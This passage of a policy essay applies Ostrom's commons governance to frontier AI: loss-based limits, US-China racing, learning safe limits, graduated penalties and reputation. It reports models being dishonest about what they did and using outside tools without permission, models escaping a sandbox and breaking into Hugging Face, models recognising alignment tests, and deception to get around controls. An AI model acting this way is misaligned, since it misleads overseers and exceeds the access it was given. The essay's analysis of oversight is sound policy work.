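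The negotiators on the ozone layer had a single number for the danger of each chemical, and perplexity is an attempt at a similar measure for AI. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Tenobrus of METR observed that perplexity reflects gains from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on training compute misses.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, though he acknowledged that they showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Within two weeks, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This is a good example of rivals cooperating step by step without a regulator, since OpenAI took a modest risk and Anthropic then matched it.

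Kaplan welcomed the idea but found three faults with basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan's examples are older OpenAI models, and their ability is measured on a scale that combines many tests. The figures appear in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

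| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could game the measure by adjusting its training so that the reported loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. This would cost almost nothing. In the repeated game, a developer gains a lot from that kind of cheating, and its rivals may take many rounds to notice.

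The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flaws in some contributed to recent incidents. So limiting the wrong quantity could make models more dangerous.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure and easier to argue about. Members of the tuna commission had plenty of data and still fought over what it meant. Each developer will be tempted to favour the measure by which its rivals would reach the limit first, and Kaplan, a senior figure at one developer, isn't neutral.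 The objections to using loss alone still hold, because the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 show that it ranks models wrongly.

### A second game between states

Even a perfect agreement among American developers would leave out Chinese ones. Amodei uses this to argue against stopping AI development completely, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He prefers to slow down only as much as the American lead allows, and to protect that lead with export controls on chips.

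How much time this provides depends on how far ahead American developers are. Chinese open-weight models have recently been about two to seven months behind, depending on the model and the test. If American developers lost a day of their lead for every day they waited, the 84 days of short waits would use up most of a four-month lead, and the 18 months of longer waits would be several times the length of that lead. They would actually lose less, because Anthropic's rule stops a new model from doing only one kind of research, and the company's other work can continue. But a slowdown as long as Lifland thinks necessary would outlast any plausible American lead.

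Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing the race. This plan applies the conditional strategy from the repeated game to governments.

Governments have some advantages over companies in keeping an agreement. Only two governments matter most, and they can compel their own companies to comply. They also expect to deal with each other for generations, so they give the future more weight than a start-up does. They have begun to talk, and Amodei mentions American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a government may value a decisive lead in AI even more than a company does, because it could bring military superiority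 as well as profit. A government would also have more ways to hide a forbidden training run. With a larger prize and slower detection, governments must value the future more for an agreement to hold, which could easily cancel the advantage of having only two players.

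## Can developers learn safe limits before a first catastrophe?

Developers learn quickly about frequent failures that do limited damage, because users run into them every day. But they cannot find the limit for a catastrophe by exceeding it and then pulling back, so they depend on less serious warnings. These help only if they resemble the catastrophe and somebody acts on them.

### Ten years of trial and error in Alanya

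The communities Ostrom studied mostly used trial and error to find rules that fitted local conditions. *Governing the Commons* describes about a hundred fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who by the early 1970s were fighting over the best places to set their nets. Their cooperative experimented for more than ten years before it had a system that worked. Every September the fishers list the usable spots and draw lots for them. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January and one spot west after that, so everyone gets a turn where the migrating fish are plentiful.

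As in Valencia, people soon noticed a bad rule and lost at most part of a season to it. The fish also kept to the same routes, so what people learned one year still held the next. Only some frontier AI failures happen under similar conditions.

| What trial and error needs | Fishing at Alanya | Everyday AI failures | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Every day's catch | Complaints within hours | None so far |
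| Mistakes people can recover from | A poor season | Usually, if the developer still controls the model | Possibly not |
| Stable conditions | The same migration each year | New models every few months | New models every few months |

When a chatbot invents a legal case or a coding agent deletes the wrong files, the developer hears about it from many users and can fix or withdraw the model. Trial and error works well for these failures because feedback comes faster than the models change.

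The British historian of science David Collingridge argued that societies struggle to control a new technology early, when they know too little about its dangers, and late, when too many people have a stake in it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that experience since the 1970s has been better than this suggests. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. But the article counts this as success only where natural systems can take the damage without collapsing suddenly or irreversibly. It lists risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest to manage, and that description fits general-purpose AI well. An AI catastrophe, like the global losses Stern described, may also leave no chance to learn from the mistake and try again.

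### What sixty safe releases prove

Suppose developers have released 60 frontier models without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same risk p, and the releases were independent, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual way to set an upper bound on p is to find the risk at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. For n releases, that means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

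The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Dividing 3 by 60 gives 0.05, so sixty safe releases are compatible with a risk of about 5 percent per release.

| Releases without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the risk per release | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 20 releases at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 64% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
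| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true risk could be a thousand times lower. A clean record of this length is too short to tell the two apart. At 20 releases a year, the industry would need 150 years to build a record as long as the one in the third row. American reactors built up a record of that length in the 30 years after Three Mile Island because about 100 were running at once.

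This conclusion assumes that releases are independent, but developers build each model on earlier ones, train it by similar methods and reuse many of the same tests. Suppose the 60 models belong to ten families, and the models in each family are either all safe or all unsafe. The record then amounts to ten trials, and the bound rises to 26 percent per family.

Releases also differ from one another. Each generation is more capable than the last, so the record comes from models weaker than the ones people worry about. Even sixty safe releases of models that couldn't help design a pathogen would provide almost no evidence about whether it is safe to release the first one that can.

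AI capabilities have also been growing faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. At the new rate, an improvement that used to take a year takes seven or eight weeks. Loss is an imperfect measure of ability and a worse one of danger, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. If a developer based its safety margin on the usual gap between successive models in 2024, that margin could easily be too small now.

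### Experiments with a built-in disaster

People might learn enough caution from the threat of a disaster, without having to live through one. Economists have tested this by giving groups a shared resource or pot of money that they could lose entirely.

James Walker and Roy Gardner, who had worked with Ostrom on the token experiments about promises and fines, let groups use a shared pool for up to 20 periods in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources* (1992). Each period, a group could lose its pool for good, and heavier use made that more likely. When following self-interest carried a real risk of destruction, every group lost its pool, usually quickly. *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas* (Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, 2012) reports that the median pool lasted six periods. A constant risk of about 11 percent per period would produce the same median. In another version,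 groups could have avoided all risk and still earned nearly the maximum, but they did not settle on that choice.

The players in those groups couldn't talk to each other. *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probalistic Destruction* (1996) repeated the experiment with face-to-face discussion. Three of five groups kept their pool safe, and the other two quickly destroyed theirs. Success depended heavily on whether a leader emerged in the discussion.

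In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues asked students to pay to prevent a probable loss. They divided the students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a group account. If the account reached €120, the group's members kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they all lost that money with a probability they knew from the start.

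| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Groups that reached the target | Expected money left for a student who pays nothing, if the group falls short | Money left for a student who pays a fair share, if the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 | €20 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 | €20 |

At 90 percent, success was worth five times as much as failure, yet half the groups failed. At 10 percent, the students were better off keeping their money. That row may be the most relevant to AI. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe would horrify most people, but a developer that weighs only its own losses may find it too small to justify giving up half of what it has. Communication seems to help here too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used much the same game with groups of 3, 7 and 11, and found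 that even very limited communication made a difference.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment on safe limits with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member 5 cents, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before contributing, the students proposed non-binding group targets and made non-binding pledges of their own contributions. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

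| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding it made cooperation collapse, even though those groups proposed higher targets and pledged more. The difference comes from the payoffs. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and everyone else contributes 15, a student who contributes only 14 saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student.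 With the 5 cents that every chip pays each student, the student gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Frontier developers are in the situation shown in the last two rows. Many of them accept that some level of capability would be too dangerous without better safeguards, but none knows where that level is. Research could narrow the range, but narrowing it slightly might not change anyone's behavior. With these payoffs, self-interest justifies buying the expensive chips only when the range shrinks from 100 chips to about 16 (15/16 + 0.05 is just under 1).

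These players were mostly students with a few euros at stake, and none of them could win a race by taking a risk. They also had little chance to learn. Botelho and colleagues gave players that chance by having groups of six play the same game 30 times. In each of up to ten periods, the players asked for tokens from a pool of unknown size, between 150 and 850 in the most uncertain version. If they asked for more than the pool held, they got nothing for that period and the game ended. A group that asked for 150 every time would collect 1,500 tokens without risk. A group that always asked for 500, the average pool size, could expect to collect about 500 in total. Groups still often ended the game at once, though pools lasted longer when players knew more about their size.

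### What developers know, and why they may be too hopeful

The people who train a model know it better than anyone else. They see failed training runs, odd behaviour in the logs, and what the model does for colleagues months before public release. An outside official writing detailed technical rules would probably focus on last year's problems. Ostrom's respect for local knowledge therefore applies to AI, at least for finding hazards and devising ways to deal with them.

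The fishers of Alanya all worked the same water, and each could see how the others' catches were going. AI developers, however, decide how much of what they learn to share with regulators and rivals. Stern noted that parties with private interests may control much of the science on an emerging technology.

Developers also gain from an optimistic reading of uncertain limits. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when the safe catch in a fishery is uncertain, political pressure tends to resolve the uncertainty in favour of catching more. Some of this optimism may arise without political pressure. Laboratory studies by Amnon Rapoport and others, which Botelho and colleagues review, found that people asked for more from a shared pool when its possible size varied more widely around the same average. One explanation is that people give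 too much weight to the best case.

Even if developers' estimates of the safe limit were unbiased, the most optimistic developer would probably set its limit too high. Suppose five developers independently estimate how capable a model can safely be, and each is as likely to guess too high as too low. The chance that at least one guesses too high is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent, and the developer with the highest estimate will be willing to go furthest. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Pooling the five estimates would remove much of the error, but only if the developers shared their evidence and the most optimistic one accepted the result.

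### Warnings that cost less than a disaster

Other industries have learned about disasters from smaller failures. Civil aviation tracks incidents in which nobody died, and nuclear operators study minor faults. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says this experience helped both industries manage rare accidents, as did several layers of protection and a limited number of well-run facilities. But it adds that such learning works best with stable or standardised designs, and that significant innovations again make the risks hard to analyse.

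People also can't learn from a near miss they never hear about. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The presidential commission on that accident treated this failure to warn as one of its main findings.

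AI law so far covers accidents better than near misses. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt. The fourth kind is closer to a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, by which time developers may have replaced the models involved. A system more like aviation's would circulate reports of near misses within days and protect people who reported their own mistakes.

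Developers can also deliberately provoke failures by testing a model before release, but these tests can miss dangers. According to a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, recent models increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake.

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can combine several kinds of evidence. An AI developer might argue that its model probably can't carry out a certain attack, that filters would block the attack if it could, and that monitors would catch whatever the filters missed. This could greatly reduce the evidence the developer needs. If each of three safeguards holds in 30 separate tests, the 3/n rule puts each one's failure rate below about 10 percent. If the safeguards fail independently, all three would fail together in fewer than about one in a thousand attempts.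 Testing the whole system directly to show this would take about 3,000 tests instead of 90. But if a single trick defeats all three, the combined failure rate could be as high as 10 percent.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious design flaws, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe.

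### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

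When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it learned from a warning much as Ostrom's communities did. Its own staff noticed the problem, they had an earlier model to compare with, and the company changed course before the public was harmed. The case also illustrates why one model's safety record is a poor guide to the next model's safety. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Astra had launched earlier the same month, and its more capable successor was already less trustworthy.

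Testing a model on a modest number of tasks can reveal common faults but would probably miss rare ones. Suppose a model misreports its work on 2 percent of tasks and its successor does so on 4 percent. Testing each on 1,000 tasks would reveal about 20 cases for the first model and 40 for the successor, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If the successor also did something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, the same test would have a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

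OpenAI did not say that GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused a catastrophe, so its decision to cancel the release is little evidence of where the catastrophic limit lies. Cancelling a release also does not remove the risks of having trained the model or of using it inside the company. Outsiders do not know how often developers have seen comparable warnings and gone ahead. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model over safety, which could mean that such warnings are rare or that developers seldom heed them.

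The decision also cost OpenAI less than it appeared to, because the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra and released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI has not yet faced a warning that would keep its best model off the market for a year while a rival sold an equally good one.

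## Can penalties start small when one breach may be irreversible?

Penalties can start small for the breaches that tend to come before a catastrophe, such as a late report or a skipped test, if someone can stop a model before an irreversible breach. By late 2026, California and New York had laws that set small fines but gave no one the power to stop a model. The European Union had both, though its power to fine was only a few months old.

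### Why a mild first fine can work

Ostrom explained graduated sanctions using the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance. Most people will follow a burdensome rule if they believe that most others follow it too and that somebody would notice a violation. A small fine supports both beliefs by showing the offender that the guard was watching and the neighbours that they aren't the only ones keeping the rule.

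A mild penalty also allows for the possibility that the rule itself is wrong. *Governing the Commons* retells a story that Margaret McKean collected in Japan, where villages closed their common land until a date the headman chose. A guard once caught a large group, including members of leading households, cutting poles early. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village fined them but let them pay with a donation to the school. Villages like this could also confiscate tools and, as a last resort, banish a family.

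Mistaken accusations are another reason to start with small penalties. Suppose each honest member has a 5 percent chance each year of being wrongly accused. If the first accusation led to expulsion, 40 percent of honest members would be expelled within ten years. If expulsion took three accusations, only about 1 percent would be. A member who cheated constantly and was caught every other year on average would still have a 95 percent chance of being expelled within the decade. But expulsion would take six years on average, and the member would keep cheating until then.

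The field evidence on graduated sanctions is favourable but patchy. They helped distinguish successes from failures in the cases Baggio and colleagues studied, but made no clear difference in the five large systems Fleischman and colleagues studied. The parties to the Montreal Protocol never used its trade sanctions.

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a penalty's form from that of a community's other features. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports an experiment in which players shared a resource and could punish one another. Some groups had graduated penalties, which depended on how much an offender had broken the rules before, and others had strict ones. Some groups chose their system, while the experimenters imposed one on the rest. Graduated penalties sustained cooperation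 better in the long term. There was only partial evidence that chosen systems worked better than imposed ones, which is weaker support than the 1992 token experiments might suggest.

The qualification "in the long term" is awkward for AI. A village can wait while offenders learn, but an advantage that takes many rounds to appear is much less useful if one early breach could cause irreversible harm.

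A small fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now thought they were paying for a service. The centres had no heavier penalty for parents who were late every day, whereas Valencia's irrigators knew that the next fine would be higher.

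### The breach nobody can punish afterwards

Graduated sanctions depend on having a second offence to punish more severely. If a developer's first serious breach releases a pathogen design or lets a system escape control permanently, raising the penalty for the next breach is useless.

A very large penalty fixed in advance doesn't solve this either, because a company can lose only what it has. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Someone who couldn't pay for all the damage from an accident has too little reason to prevent it. Anthropic was worth over $1.3 trillion after its first day on the stock market (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). In the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, seizing the entire company at that price would recover 13 percent of the damage. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the expected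 damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $13 billion. In practice, a company that had just caused a catastrophe would be worth far less than $1.3 trillion, and there might be no functioning court to seize it.

The managers who make the decision can lose even less than the shareholders. Criminal liability would give them a personal stake, but it too applies after the event.

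### A ladder of earlier breaches

One answer is to punish dangerous conduct before it does harm. Police arrest drunk drivers who haven't hit anyone, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because operators were asleep on duty. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described regulators who begin with persuasion and warnings, move up to fines, and can finally suspend or revoke a licence. They argued that regulators can start gently because they have severe penalties available.

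For frontier AI, graduated penalties might begin with a small fine for a late incident report. A developer that skipped a promised test would pay a larger fine and have to let outsiders run the test. One that guarded its model weights badly would have to stop training stronger models until it had fixed the problem. A developer that deployed a model without authorisation would lose the right to run it.

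Escalating penalties would help only if catastrophes usually followed smaller, detectable breaches. Suppose a reckless developer commits three such breaches before a catastrophe, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of noticing each. If those chances are independent, inspectors have a 66 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.7³). If the developer hides all three in the same way, the chance is nearer 30 percent. A developer could also obey every rule and still lose control of a model, leaving no breach to punish.

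The most severe penalty also has to come early enough. An order to withdraw a model works if the model runs only on its developer's computers, but achieves little once the weights are public. Graduated penalties for open-weight models must therefore reach their most severe level before the weights are published.

A temporary suspension has some advantages over a fine. If a company has revenue of $10 billion a year, half of it from one model, two weeks without that model would cost it about $190 million in sales, and that amount would grow with the company without new legislation. A suspension also stops the dangerous activity while officials investigate. But a mistaken suspension does more damage than a mistaken fine, particularly to customers who depend on the model, so it would need to be backed by good evidence or open to a quick appeal.

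### The penalties on the books in late 2026

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table compares two of these state laws with the European rules and the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul. The third column shows how long a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalty.

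| Rules | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it | Enforcer | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 53 minutes | State attorney general | None in the law |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 53 minutes, then 2 hours 38 minutes | State attorney general | None in the law |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | European Commission | Yes, within the EU |
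| EU code of practice | None of its own | – | Commission, through the Act | Through the Act |
| Seoul commitments | None | – | Nobody | None |

In California, the penalty applies only to large developers. The attorney general has to sue to collect it, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was. Developers can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making certain false statements about risk, or breaking their own safety framework. Penalizing developers for breaking their own framework gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

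Earlier versions of both American laws were stronger. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties for the most serious violations at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and at 30 percent for repeat violations. For the $140 million training run in the earlier example, the caps would have been $14 million and $42 million. New York's legislature first passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final ones. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it.

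The European Union's rules come closest to Ostrom's graduated sanctions. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk and, finally, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company for refusing at any of these steps. Developers had a year to adjust, because the duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine began a year later. Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission considers their commitments under the code when setting fines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

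The EU can order a model withdrawn from its market, but that would not stop an American developer from using the model in its own laboratory. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it did so under export controls rather than as the last step in a series of escalating penalties.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Several companies missed the deadline and faced only some criticism. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the September 2026 agreement between leading developers and the White House is also nonbinding.

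### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident was an early test of California's graduated penalties, and it didn't trigger even the lowest step. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the law's requirement of death, injury or catastrophic harm, and its exclusion of safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. SB 53 therefore didn't require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at another company.

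This is a more serious defect than the size of the fine. SB 53 follows an approach described in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), in which government trusts companies to manage their risks but checks their claims, so that lawmakers have better evidence for later rules. A law with that purpose needs the reports to work, even if it can manage with small fines. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

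California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said the purpose was to determine whether the company should be legally accountable. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, Duball reports, and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating several developers. By late November AI companies also faced private lawsuits over loss of control, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

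So the first response came through general investigative powers. Even if SB 53 had covered all 100 cases in those notices, and a court had imposed the maximum penalty for each, the penalties would have totaled $100 million, less than four days' revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

### Fines, revenue and the chance of getting caught

Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. Stan also reports heavy losses, but a company that raises tens of billions from investors will not change its plans over $1 million.

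A percentage-based maximum keeps up better with growth, but with a delay, because the EU calculates it from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could be at most about $138 million, which the company was taking in every day and a half.

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If a company gains G from a breach and has a probability p of paying a fine F, a company that considers only money will break the rule whenever G is larger than pF. For example, if skipping a month of tests lets it launch a model early and gain $40 million, it will skip them whenever pF is less than $40 million.

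| Chance of paying the fine | Expected fine at $1 million | Expected fine at $300 million | Fine needed to cancel a $40 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $15 million | $800 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $60 million | $200 million |
| 80% | $800,000 | $240 million | $50 million |

A single $1 million fine doesn't deter this breach even if detection is certain. The EU's maximum for a $10 billion company, $300 million, deters it once the chance of paying is above about 13 percent. In this formula, doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine. In practice, detection is probably worth more, because inspectors who discover a skipped test can also require the company to run it. Daniel Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), likewise found that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the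 severity of the punishment, though companies may be more calculating than ordinary criminals.

Regulators also depend on companies to report their own failures, and heavy fines can discourage that. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, hiding a breach that carries a $1 million fine costs a company $200,000 on average. A company that thinks only of money will report the breach only if doing so costs less. Penalties should therefore be close to nothing for breaches that a developer reports promptly, and severe for concealment. Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions fits AI well here, because light penalties at the low end help monitors find out about breaches.

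Employees can also detect breaches, but they risk penalties themselves. Duball, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but colleagues who saw the dismissals may be reluctant to rely on that protection.

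### Reputation as a penalty

Critics can damage a company's reputation without waiting for a legislature. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it says could escape human control. It also alleges that Anthropic uses its safety image to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

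The signatories seldom agree about AI. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, have a commercial interest. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, and Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 five days later.

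Some of the charges are better supported than others. In February, Anthropic did drop its unilateral commitment to pause, as the organisers point out in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Their claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to accept, because Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each revision. Its rivals have weakened their pledges too, and Anthropic had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index, although the institute's chair and president both signed the statement. The organisers say they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair complaint about hypocrisy, but penalising a company on this basis creates an odd incentive, since a rival could avoid the same treatment by claiming less about its own safety.

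Anthropic had answered some of these points before the statement appeared. It defended dropping the pause by arguing that careful developers would otherwise fall behind careless ones. On lobbying, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded in October to criticism of a leaked draft bill. He said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that this missed the draft's central problem.

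Investors showed no alarm. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American indexes fell to seven-month lows. The company's value fell short of an earlier hope of $2 trillion, but Tangermann links the poor timing to a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and to wider doubts about AI spending. Barnett and King could measure how chemical accidents affected share prices because they knew how those shares normally moved. Anthropic's shares had no trading history, so nobody can say what the price would have been without the statement.

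The effect on staff and allies may matter more, but would take longer to show. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Amodei says recruits care about a company's safety practices, so a worse reputation among researchers could hurt hiring. Anthropic announced its 14-day waits twelve days after the statement, but the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism had any influence. Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September.

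Public criticism is also hard to scale to the severity of a breach, and it falls most easily on companies that disclose incidents. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Other developers may have had similar incidents and protected their reputations by keeping quiet.

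## Who writes the rules, and who bears the risk?

Developers write their own safety frameworks, and they had better access than anyone else when the European Union drafted its code of practice. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm had no part in writing either. Ostrom's participation principle is of limited help because the villagers she studied managed risks to themselves, and she deliberately excluded groups that could seriously harm others from her study.

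### The wording of the principle

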